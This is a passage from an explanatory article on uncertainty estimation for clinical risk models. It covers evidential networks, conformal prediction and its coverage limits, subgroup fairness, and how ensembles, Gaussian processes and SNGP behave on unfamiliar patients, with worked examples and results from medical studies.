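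*Position* recommends starting from the task and using whichever measure performs best on it, without labelling the measure aleatoric or epistemic. For a treatment decision, one candidate is the share of networks that predict a risk above the treatment threshold, which Dusenberry and colleagues also calculated. This measure doesn't require splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and a doctor can understand it without knowing information theory. It doesn't show how far above or below the threshold the predicted risks are, so it needs to be reported with their range.

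### Evidential learning

An evidential network is trained to predict the spread directly. For a yes-or-no outcome, it outputs two positive numbers, a and b, that act like counts of similar past patients with and without the outcome. The risk is a / (a + b), and larger counts mean a less uncertain estimate. With a = 4 and b = 6, the risk is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With a = 40 and b = 60, the risk is still 0.4, but the standard deviation is 5 points. The method needs only one network and one pass to give both the risk and its uncertainty, which makes it attractive where computing power is scarce.

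The training data don't show how wide the spread should be. Each patient has a single outcome, which is evidence about the risk but not about how uncertain that risk is. A common form of training averages the log loss over the whole distribution of risks. For the earlier group in which 40% had the outcome, a distribution split between 0.1 and 0.7 has an average loss of 0.92, against 0.67 for one concentrated at 0.4. This training therefore narrows the distribution by making a and b ever larger, however few patients the network has learned from.

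*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to users' clicks on ranked results, cites proofs that these losses are lowest when the distribution collapses to a single point. Developers prevent the collapse by penalizing narrow distributions and stopping training early, so the distribution's width depends partly on the strength of the penalty and when they stop. Gillis and Trappenberg list sensitivity to the penalty and the difficulty of calibrating the counts among the method's known weaknesses.

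Defenders reply that the spread is still a reasonable proxy, and *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* uses it as one. A hospital could test this by checking whether patients with wide distributions are also those whose predicted risks change most when developers retrain the network. Even if they are, a range of 25% to 55% from an evidential network would not mean the same as the CRASH calculator's 95% interval, because a different penalty could have produced a range half as wide from the same patients.

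## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and for whom?

Conformal prediction turns a model's predicted risk into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true outcome at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%. This rate, called the coverage, doesn't depend on how the developers trained the model, unlike the width of an evidential network's range. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. But the coverage is an average over patients, so a hospital can reach 90% overall while the sets miss the true outcome far more often for its sickest patients.

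### From a risk to a set of outcomes

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, starts with a trained model and n held-out patients whose outcomes the analysts know. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the following steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage.
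2. Give each held-out patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible outcome would have, and include every outcome whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

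With 99 held-out patients and 90% coverage, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.72, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 0.28.

| Predicted risk | Probability of no event | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.85 | No event |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | Event, no event |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | Event |

The prediction set for every patient with a risk between 0.28 and 0.72 contains both outcomes. A very accurate model can have a cut-off below 0.5, and the set for a patient with a risk near 0.5 is then empty because neither outcome is probable enough to include.

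### Why the coverage holds

The proof requires one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the held-out patients and the new patient are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This is true if they are all random draws from the same population.

Suppose someone lines up all 100 patients by score, using the new patient's true outcome. By exchangeability, the new patient is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new patient's score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores. That happens when the new patient is in one of the first 90 positions, which has a probability of 90/100. For any n, and provided that no two scores are tied,

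1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true outcome) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, which affects only how useful the sets are. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random collections of outcomes, just large enough to reach the guaranteed coverage.

The 90% is also an average over the held-out groups that the analysts might have drawn. A hospital calibrates once, with one group, so its long-run coverage depends on that group. With 99 held-out patients, coverage will probably be between about 83% and 95%. With 1,000, it will usually be between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about that many.

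### An average over patients

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a hypothetical doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges with 95% coverage could be wrong for every patient under 25 if that group made up no more than 5% of patients and the ranges were right often enough for older ones.

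Patients would prefer 95% coverage for people exactly like themselves. Barber and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee this unless its ranges are infinitely long on average. Because a detailed medical record is practically unique, we can't rule out from the data that outcomes change abruptly at that exact combination of age, history and symptoms. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates the result for prediction sets, which can meet this guarantee only if they are trivial, for example by always including every outcome.

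A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude way to meet it is to raise overall coverage to 99.5%. The prediction sets then miss 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fall within one tenth of the population, that group's error rate is 5%. But the sets become very large, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. Coverage for a limited list of groups is achievable, however.

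The coverage guarantee also doesn't apply separately to patients who get a definite answer. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so if no set is empty, all the errors fall on patients with a single-outcome set. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two ways to reach 90% coverage on a yes-or-no question. In one, 80% of patients get a correct single answer, 10% a wrong one and 10% both outcomes. In the other, 90% get both outcomes and 10% get a wrong single answer, so every definite answer is wrong. The second case is extreme, but a doctor who reads "90% coverage" as "90% of the definite answers are right" could be badly mistaken.

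### Rare outcomes

If 5% of patients have an event, a program that always answers "no event" has 95% coverage and misses every case. Conformal prediction can do the same. Suppose a useless model gives every patient a risk of 5%. Patients without the event score 0.05 and patients with it score 0.95, so the cut-off for 90% coverage is 0.05 and every prediction set contains only "no event". A better model catches some events, but patients without the event still largely determine the cut-off because they make up 95% of the held-out group.

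Class-by-class calibration fixes this by calculating one cut-off from the held-out patients who had the event and another from those who did not. Suppose there are 99 of each. If the 90th smallest score among patients with the event is 0.97, the set includes "event" whenever the predicted risk is at least 0.03. If the 90th smallest score among the others is 0.12, the set includes "no event" whenever the risk is at most 0.12. A patient at 0.02 then gets "no event", a patient at 0.08 gets both outcomes, and a patient at 0.20 gets "event". On average, the set now includes "event" for at least 90% of the patients who will have one.

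If the model is well calibrated, 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.20 will not have the event, so a prediction set containing only "event" at that risk is easy to misread. The set excludes "no event" only because few patients without the event have a predicted risk that high.

Calibrating each class separately also needs more data. At a 5% event rate, finding 99 patients with the event takes about 1,980 held-out patients. Each class needs at least 9 patients for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer patients, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, so every set has to include that outcome.

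Mehrtens and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a network that sorts skin lesions into seven types, calibrating it on 500 images with one cut-off for all types. Overall coverage matched the target, but coverage was above target only for ordinary moles, the most common type, and below it for every other type, including melanoma. When the researchers grouped the seven types into benign and malignant, most prediction sets contained both, so they didn't help a doctor decide on treatment.

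### Why a set is not an interval around a risk

For a yes-or-no outcome, the prediction set depends only on the predicted risk, as entropy does. The 54-year-old with a head injury and a predicted risk of 0.59 would get the same set whether the plausible risks ranged from 0.477 to 0.693 or from 0.081 to 0.891. At the cut-off of 0.72, that set contains both outcomes. It reflects uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, but not about the risk estimate of 0.59.

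Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, argues that prediction sets are the wrong goal when most true risks are well away from 0 and 1, because even someone who knew every patient's true risk would often have to include both outcomes. Barber asks whether an interval for the risk itself could have the same kind of guarantee, with no assumptions about the population.

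Such intervals exist, but they are too wide to be useful. Barber proved that if a procedure's intervals contain the true risk for 90% of patients in every possible population, they must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. (The theorem applies when no exact record has a positive probability of recurring, which is close to the truth for detailed records.)

In one imaginary hospital, every patient has a risk of 50%. In another, half the patients have a risk of 0% and half a risk of 100%, with no visible pattern. Each record occurs only once, with an outcome of 0 or 1, so the data from the two hospitals look the same. A procedure that has to work in both must therefore give risk intervals that reach 0% or 100%, even in the hospital where everyone's risk is 50%.

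Barber's formula gives the shortest possible average length of a 90% interval. The table shows this length for populations in which everyone has the same risk.

| True risk of every patient | Shortest average length of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25 percentage points |
| 20% | 75 percentage points |
| 50% | 90 percentage points |

More data can't shorten these intervals, because the limit doesn't depend on the number of patients. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about a patient's median outcome. Without assumptions, nobody can estimate that median more accurately than they can predict the next outcome. The CRASH calculator's interval is much narrower because it relies on the assumption that a logistic regression has the right form. Ensembles and Bayesian networks also rely on assumptions, though theirs are harder to state.

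Assumption-free guarantees are possible for groups. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) covers calibration when analysts fix the groups in advance. If 120 of 1,000 held-out patients in a group had the event, the group's true rate is probably between 10% and 14%, whatever the model. Barber also points to Venn predictors, which give two estimates. In a simple version, analysts add the new patient to a group and calculate the group's event rate twice, once as if the patient had the event and once as if not. With 12 events among 99 earlier patients, the two rates are 13% and 12%. A wide gap means the group is small, but a narrow gap doesn't show that everyone in the group has the same risk.

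### What temperature scaling does to the sets

Correcting an overconfident model with temperature scaling doesn't change its conformal prediction sets for a yes-or-no outcome. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which keeps the held-out scores in the same order, so the cut-off comes from the same patient and the same new patients fall on each side of it. With class-by-class calibration, this is true of any correction that keeps patients in the same order, including Platt scaling with a positive slope. A hospital can therefore have valid prediction sets even when the risks shown on the screen are badly miscalibrated.

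With many possible outcomes, the effect depends on the score. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) compares the simple score described above with an adaptive one, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely outcome downwards until it reaches the true one. Developers use the adaptive score because it tends to spread coverage more evenly between easy and hard cases. Dabah and Tirer tested both scores on everyday photographs, with a coverage target of 90%. The class gap in the table is the average deviation from 90% in the 5% of classes with the largest deviations.

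| Photographs | Set size, simple score: before → after | Set size, adaptive score: before → after | Class gap, adaptive score: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 points |

Overall coverage stayed at 90%. Temperature scaling made the adaptive sets larger because it spreads the probability over more classes, so a set needs more classes to reach the cut-off. The cut-off also falls, but usually not by enough to compensate. Dabah and Tirer suggest using two temperatures, one for the probabilities users see and another for building the sets.

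When a network is overconfident, its prediction sets can also be small for images it misclassifies. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, show two photographs to which a network gave top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. It classified one correctly but ranked the true class of the other 27th. Scores based on these probabilities can give both photographs a small set. The raw scores from the last layer were much lower for the misclassified photograph, so the researchers used them to enlarge the sets for unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100 at 99% coverage, this still reduced the average adaptive set from 25.8 classes to 22.9, because familiar images needed fewer.

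### Prostate biopsies

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied class-by-class calibration to a system that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. They set the coverage at 99.9% and tested the system on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. On its own, the system misclassified 14 biopsies. With conformal prediction, it misclassified one, calling a cancer benign, and gave both answers for 175 (22%), which would go to a pathologist.

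Most of the improvement comes from leaving the difficult cases undecided. A plain rule that sent the least certain 22% of biopsies to a pathologist might have removed as many errors. The 99.9% is also not strictly guaranteed, because that takes at least 999 held-out biopsies per class and the researchers had 471 benign ones and 366 with cancer. If each biopsy is treated as independent, one missed cancer out of 354 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.6%. That upper limit is probably too low, because the 794 biopsies came from only 123 men.

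The system gave a single answer much less often on 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as benign growths that resemble cancer. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but it gave both answers for 143 biopsies (80%), which is safe but saves the pathologist little work. None of the benign look-alikes got a correct single answer.

Grading the cancers from 1 to 5 was harder, partly because pathologists often disagree. At 80% coverage, the prediction sets left out the reference grade in 18% of cancers, while the system's single best guess was wrong in 33%. But only 37% of cancers got a set containing just the correct grade. Olsson and colleagues also compared the sets with the grades that 23 specialists gave to 87 other biopsies. The 80% sets included 83% of the specialists' individual grades, so the width of the sets roughly matched the disagreement among experts.

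The error rates exceeded the chosen level on slides from other scanners and laboratories, as can happen when exchangeability fails. A statistical test needed only 49 biopsies to detect a new scanner, and only 10 and 12 at two hospitals where both the scanner and the laboratory were different.

### Grading a narrowed spine

A prediction set for disease severity should not skip a grade, since "none or severe" would make little sense to a doctor. In *Improving Trustworthiness of AI Disease Severity Rating in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Angelopoulos and Pomerantz (2022) built sets of neighbouring grades for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal that presses on nerves. Their method starts with the most likely of four grades, from none to severe, and keeps adding the more likely neighbouring grade until the total probability reaches a threshold calculated from held-out patients.

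They took 6,093 gradings from the MRI scans of 409 patients, used 5% of the patients for calibration, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Overall coverage was 90.1%, and the average set contained 1.28 grades. The table shows how this varied along the lower spine, from top to bottom.

| Disc | Average severity (0 to 3) | Coverage | Grades per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12–L1 | 0.04 | 98.6% | 1.04 |
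| L1–L2 | 0.18 | 95.4% | 1.12 |
| L2–L3 | 0.48 | 90.1% | 1.26 |
| L3–L4 | 0.75 | 85.7% | 1.42 |
| L4–L5 | 1.06 | 83.2% | 1.48 |
| L5–S1 | 0.71 | 85.7% | 1.41 |

The prediction sets were larger where the disease was worse, but not large enough. At L4–L5 they missed the true grade 17% of the time, compared with 1.4% at T12–L1, where almost nobody has stenosis. Coverage was also lower for mild and moderate stenosis than for none or severe. Some of the misses may be due to errors in the reference grades, which a program extracted from radiologists' reports by searching for keywords.

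Set size was still informative. Among the 70 patients with the largest average sets, 17 had a significant anomaly on the scan, such as metal implants, blurring from movement or a tumour. In a random sample of 70, five did. A radiologist could use large sets as a prompt to check the scan, whatever the exact coverage.

### Coverage for groups of patients

Calibrating each group separately, as with classes, is meant to fix uneven coverage, but it can make coverage worse in a small group. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on forecasts for people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The models predicted later brain and memory measurements from a single visit, and conformal prediction put a range around each prediction. A visit counted as covered only if every measurement fell within its range.

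Zhong and colleagues checked coverage for the highest-risk group in 68 combinations across two cohorts, two models and two coverage levels. In 57 of them, at least one of two standard methods fell below the target coverage for this group, although overall coverage was as intended. The table shows one model in a cohort of 400 people, with a coverage target of 95%.

| Group | Visits | One cut-off for everyone | Separate cut-offs | Repaired |
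|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the APOE4 risk gene | 45 | 95.6% | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| More severe dementia (CDR-SB above 4) | 40 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 95.0% |
| Low memory-test score (MMSE below 24) | 45 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 95.6% |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| Non-White | 81 | 100% | 82.7% | 97.5% |

Separate cut-offs did badly because each was calculated from only a few held-out patients. A 95% range needs at least 19 patients, and with fewer, the standard method makes the range infinite. Zhong and colleagues instead used the largest score available to keep the range usable. Coverage with n patients is then only n / (n + 1), or 80% with four.

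A single cut-off fails for a different reason, which more data can't fix. If the forecasts for a group are often badly wrong, a range that suits the whole population is too narrow for that group. The researchers estimate that a single cut-off left coverage for groups at high clinical or genetic risk 6.1 percentage points too low on average. The average shortfall for groups defined by age, sex, education or race was zero, but coverage was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for those with little education.

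The repair pools scores from several rounds of training and testing to get more patients per group, then calibrates each group separately. If a group is still too small, its range can't be narrower than the population's. This restored coverage for nearly every high-risk group, but the ranges for the first three groups in the table were about 1.3 to 1.5 times as wide as with one cut-off for everyone.

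Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Tilted Mondrian* that coverage can be right for each group as a whole and still differ substantially between finer subgroups. A hospital that calibrates separately for men and women, for example, has no guarantee for women over 80. The paper's method reduces such differences without retraining the model. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes another method, which doesn't require data on patients' sensitive characteristics. The paper also reports that existing fairness methods often achieve better group coverage with much larger prediction sets, which are less useful to a doctor.

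Equal coverage may not be the right aim if it gives some groups much larger prediction sets than others. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomized trials in which equalizing coverage led to unequal results between groups once people used the sets to make decisions.

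## Do uncertainty estimates hold for patients unlike the training data?

A doctor most needs a warning when a patient is unlike anyone in the training data. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover such a patient, because it assumes that new patients come from the same population as the held-out ones. Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks should do better in principle, since networks that fit the same training patients can make different predictions for other patients. But in tests on clinical records their predictions often agree, and some of these models become more certain as the data become less plausible.

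### Why networks can agree about an unfamiliar patient

Suppose five networks estimate a risk from one blood result. For each standard deviation above the average, their scores z rise by 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The table shows the lowest and highest of the five predictions.

| Standard deviations above average | Scores z | Risks | Gap between risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 77% to 86% | 9 points |
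| 10 | 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 1.6 points |
| 30 | 12 to 18 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01 points |

The networks' scores move apart as a patient's result becomes more extreme, but the sigmoid squeezes the predicted risks together. Hein and colleagues proved that a single ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% far from the training data. Averaging several networks with similar slopes doesn't change that. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) attributes this to the way networks divide all possible patients into open-ended regions. Averaging widens the uncertain strip between regions, but the averaged prediction stays confident across large areas.

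Unfamiliar patients can also have ordinary values in an unusual combination. Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support*, consider these patients the more important case in medicine. A ReLU network tends to connect the known cases on either side of a gap with a nearly straight line, so all the networks in an ensemble make similar predictions in the gap. They demonstrated this by training a network on clusters of points that alternated between high and low values. When they removed some clusters, the network's curve ran straight between the remaining ones. The log loss does not reward networks for disagreeing where there are no training patients. The networks in Monte Carlo dropout also share their weights, which limits their differences further.

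### Corrupted values and missing patient groups

Ulmer and colleagues tested this on intensive-care records from two databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays) and eICU (38,072 stays). Their networks predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. They compared single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and three kinds of ensemble. They also included two models that only measure how unusual a record is. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unusual patient. The other was a similar but simpler statistical model.

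They scored each method by its detection AUC, which shows how well its uncertainty ranks unfamiliar patients above ordinary ones.

In the first test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 features. For most methods, detection got worse as the corruption grew, with scores falling far below 0.5. The exceptions were the two models of unusual records, along with variational inference and an "anchored" ensemble, which pulls each network towards a different random starting point. But the variational network predicted mortality poorly, with an AUC of 0.63 on MIMIC-III against 0.85 for an ordinary network. The researchers suspect its uncertainty came from a bad fit.

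Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, also found that ensembles gave more confident predictions when input values were corrupted. They point out that this can be reasonable. If risk rises with body temperature, a recorded temperature of 100°C should produce a very high predicted risk. A hospital can catch such impossible values with a simple range check before the model runs.

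Patient groups missing from the training data are harder to detect. Ulmer and colleagues removed a whole group from training, such as women or people with epilepsy, and brought it back for testing. Of the 11 groups tested in MIMIC-III, the methods, including the autoencoder, detected only newborns. The researchers also trained networks on one database and tested them on the other. The table gives four results for networks trained on MIMIC-III, which had an AUC of 0.85 for ordinary patients.

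| Patients not in the training data | Features that differed significantly | Did the networks' uncertainty detect them? | Mortality AUC, single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | Yes | 0.35 |
| Emergency admissions | 59% | Hardly better than chance | 0.74 |
| Elective admissions | 64% | No | 0.88 |
| Patients in eICU | Records almost completely separate | Not reliably | 0.87 |

The lack of warning from the uncertainty estimates is dangerous for emergency admissions, because the network also ranked these patients less accurately. Part of that drop may be due to a small training set, since emergency admissions make up 87% of the data and the network was trained without them. For elective admissions and eICU patients, the lack of warning may have done little harm, since the network ranked them as well as ordinary patients. However, AUC doesn't measure whether their predicted risks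 were well calibrated.

Meijerink and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in MIMIC-III. Their ensemble's uncertainty was highest for emergency admissions, which it predicted relatively badly, and quite low for elective ones, which it predicted well. However, they measured uncertainty as the entropy of the ensemble's average predicted risk, which depends only on that average. Emergency patients are probably sicker, so more of them would have predicted risks near 50%, and therefore high entropy, whether or not they resembled the training data.

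### Disagreement among patients with the same risk

Lindenmeyer and colleagues tried to separate disagreement from risk. They used transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict death in hospital on MIMIC-III. One version was an ensemble of 33 networks with an AUC of 0.868, and the other had two Bayesian layers and an AUC of 0.862. They removed the half of patients with the highest uncertainty and measured how much the AUC rose for the rest.

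| Measure of uncertainty | Rise in AUC, ensemble | Rise in AUC, Bayesian layers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predictions | 0.075 | 0.073 |
| Disagreement (mutual information) | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement among patients with similar risks | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Most of the apparent benefit of mutual information came from predicted risk, not from disagreement between networks. When the researchers compared patients only with others at a similar predicted risk, the benefit almost disappeared. They conclude that both methods badly underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

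The test supports that conclusion only indirectly. All the patients came from the same hospital as the training data, so few may have been unlike those in the training data. Even a perfect measure of that difference might therefore have helped little.

### Blood pressure from pulse signals

Two studies from QUMPHY, a European research project, tested networks that estimate blood pressure from a light sensor on the skin, like those in smartwatches. Because these networks don't predict a probability, their outputs don't pass through a sigmoid, which would confine them between 0 and 1. The disagreement between networks can therefore keep growing as the data become less familiar.

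In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) used recordings from surgical patients. In one version of their test, the training, calibration and test data came from the same 1,293 people, while in the other, each set came from different people. For the larger of two networks, the table shows how often the true systolic blood pressure fell within intervals meant to contain it 68% of the time.

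| Method | Same people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 66% | 65% |
| Single network with conformal prediction | 68% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 76% | 68% |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 70% | 63% |

For new people, the uncorrected ensemble's coverage was on target and both corrections made it worse, though conformal intervals with a 95% target still had about the right coverage. Bench and colleagues suspect this happened because the people in the calibration and test sets were not similar enough.

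Chance may also have contributed. The calibration set had 16,200 recordings but only 45 people, and recordings from one person resemble each other. If each person counted as a single independent measurement, coverage could range from about 55% to 80% by chance. A hospital that calibrates on thousands of recordings from a few dozen patients would have the same problem.

Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, trained networks on the surgical patients and tested them on four outside datasets. For people with cardiovascular disease, a single network's average error rose by 51%, from 12.8 to 19.3 mmHg, but its stated uncertainty rose by only 15%, from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg. In an ensemble of five networks, the spread between the networks rose more sharply, from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg.

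The researchers judged the intervals by the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the true value lies outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true value and the nearest end of the interval. An interval from 100 to 140 therefore scores 40 if it contains the true pressure, and 240 if the true pressure is 145. The table shows the average score over 68% and 95% intervals for the ensemble with conformal prediction.

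| People tested | Mean systolic pressure (mmHg) | Average error (mmHg) | Winkler score | Score ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical patients, same source as training | 115 | 12.3 | 62.2 | 5.0 |
| People with cardiovascular disease | 128 | 16.8 | 89.1 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, from MIMIC-III | 134 | 18.3 | 100.8 | 5.5 |
| Intensive care, from MIMIC-II | 132 | 19.1 | 106.4 | 5.6 |

Larger errors raise the score even when the intervals have the right width, so the last column divides the score by the error. If errors follow a bell curve, ideal intervals would give a ratio of about 4.8, and intervals that stayed the same while errors grew by half would give about 5.9. The ensemble's intervals therefore seem to have widened for unfamiliar people, but not enough. On the fourth dataset, which covers 40 mostly healthy volunteers, the best methods had smaller errors than on the surgical patients.

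Dropout gave much worse intervals when the networks did not also estimate the noise in the readings. The spread between dropout runs leaves out the ordinary variation in blood pressure, so intervals based on it alone are far too narrow. Even for surgical patients, the 95% intervals had a score of 403, which a conformal correction reduced to 82.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data by design. It assumes that similar patients have similar scores. A function called the kernel gives the correlation k between two patients' scores, and a common choice is

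k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between their records and ℓ is the length scale, which controls how quickly the correlation falls. Before training, every patient has the same expected score m, with a standard deviation s. Suppose the training patients with one particular record establish that their score is z₀. For a new patient at distance d from them, the model gives

expected score = m + k × (z₀ − m)

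standard deviation = s × √(1 − k²)

Here is an example with m = −3 (a risk of 5%), s = 2 and z₀ = 0 (a risk of 50%).

| Distance, in length scales | Correlation k | Expected score | Risk at that score | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | −1.2 | 23% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −2.6 | 7% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −3.0 | 5% | 2.0 |

For patients very unlike those in the training data, the predicted risk returns to its starting value and the uncertainty rises to its maximum. This prevents the extreme risk estimates that ReLU networks produce, but a critically ill patient with an unfamiliar disease could get a risk of 5%. The uncertainty has to appear next to the risk, because a doctor who saw only the 5% would be falsely reassured.

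Gaussian processes also require a lot of computation. The exact method needs the correlation between every pair of training patients, which is over 200 million numbers for 15,000 patients, and doubling the number of patients multiplies the work by about eight. Ulmer and colleagues tried to include Gaussian processes in their comparison, but the method couldn't handle the full dataset and produced no useful solution on smaller samples. Distances between raw records also become less informative with hundreds of features, because almost every patient is then far from every other.

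### A network with a Gaussian-process output layer

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, combines the two approaches. A network converts each record into a list of learned features, and a Gaussian process in the last layer measures distances between those features. An ordinary network could give an unfamiliar patient the same features as a familiar one. Spectral normalization prevents this by limiting how much each layer can change distances.

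The layers are residual, so each adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g multiplies the distance between any two patients by at most c, and c is below 1, their distance after the layer is between 1 − c and 1 + c times what it was before, so no layer can give two different patients the same output. To reduce computation, SNGP replaces the exact kernel with an approximation whose size doesn't depend on the number of patients.

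In *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025) tested SNGP on 7,664 men with prostate cancer, of whom 536 (7%) died of it within 13 years. They compared it with an ensemble of 500 networks and a Bayesian network trained by variational inference. SNGP has an explicit prior because its kernel specifies how predictions should behave away from the training data. In the other two models, that behaviour depends on the weights and training, so their priors are implicit.

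SNGP was as accurate as the others, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.857 for the ensemble and 0.863 for the Bayesian network. All three had an ECE of 0.011. The methods differed in their uncertainty estimates, which Blattmann and colleagues measured by the variance of z. Log loss should be higher for men with more uncertain scores, and it was with SNGP, but it was lower with the ensemble and the Bayesian network.

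Blattmann and colleagues attribute this to the log loss used in training, which makes the variance of z roughly proportional to 1 / (p(1 − p)). This is 4 at a risk of 50% and 51 at a risk of 2%, so the networks appear to disagree most about the men at lowest risk, whose predictions are usually right. Blattmann and colleagues call this a bias, but some of the disagreement may reflect real uncertainty about z. Among 100 similar men with a risk of 2%, only about two will die, which is little evidence for estimating z, although the same data are enough to estimate the risk to within a few percentage points. Log loss also tends to be low for men at very low risk, so it would be fairer to compare men with similar predicted risks.

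The researchers' artificial dataset gives clearer evidence. One of its inputs determined how common the outcome was, and the other determined the number of training points. SNGP's uncertainty rose where training points were scarce and was unaffected by noise in the outcomes. The uncertainty of the other two methods depended mainly on that noise.

Blattmann and colleagues didn't test SNGP on patients outside the cancer trial. They cite two earlier studies that compared it with ensembles for predicting delirium and death in hospital, including Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. They report that in these studies SNGP was better than ensembles at detecting unfamiliar patients and about as accurate. Much of this evidence comes from one group in Leipzig, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

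### Does distance show which patients are unfamiliar?

A patient can be clinically unfamiliar without having an unusual record. Elective patients in eICU differed significantly from the rest in 81% of their features, but when Ulmer and colleagues plotted the records, the two groups overlapped. Small average differences in many features don't put each patient far from the others. Meijerink and colleagues found that an autoencoder was much better than ensembles at detecting unfamiliar groups defined by sex, ethnicity or type of admission, but not those defined by illness. If the records don't include the symptom or test that distinguishes a new disease, no measure of distance can detect it.

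A record can also be far from the training data for reasons that hardly affect the accuracy of its prediction. The MIMIC-III and eICU records were almost completely separate, yet networks trained on either database predicted deaths in the other with an AUC of 0.87. A method based on distance might flag nearly every patient at a new hospital, and staff would soon ignore it. Distance also depends on which features the developers choose and how they scale them, which determines, for example, how much a ten-year difference in age counts relative to a difference in blood pressure. Before using distance as a warning, a hospital would need to check that predicted risks are less accurate for its more distant patients.

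### Conformal prediction when the patients change

Suppose a hospital calibrates its prediction sets on 800 patients under 65 and 200 older ones. Coverage is 95% for the younger patients and 70% for the older ones, or 90% overall. At a second hospital, where 80% of patients are 65 or over, the same cut-off covers only 75% of patients.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, corrects for this. Each held-out patient with record x gets a weight:

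w(x) = how common such records are at the new hospital / how common they are at the old one

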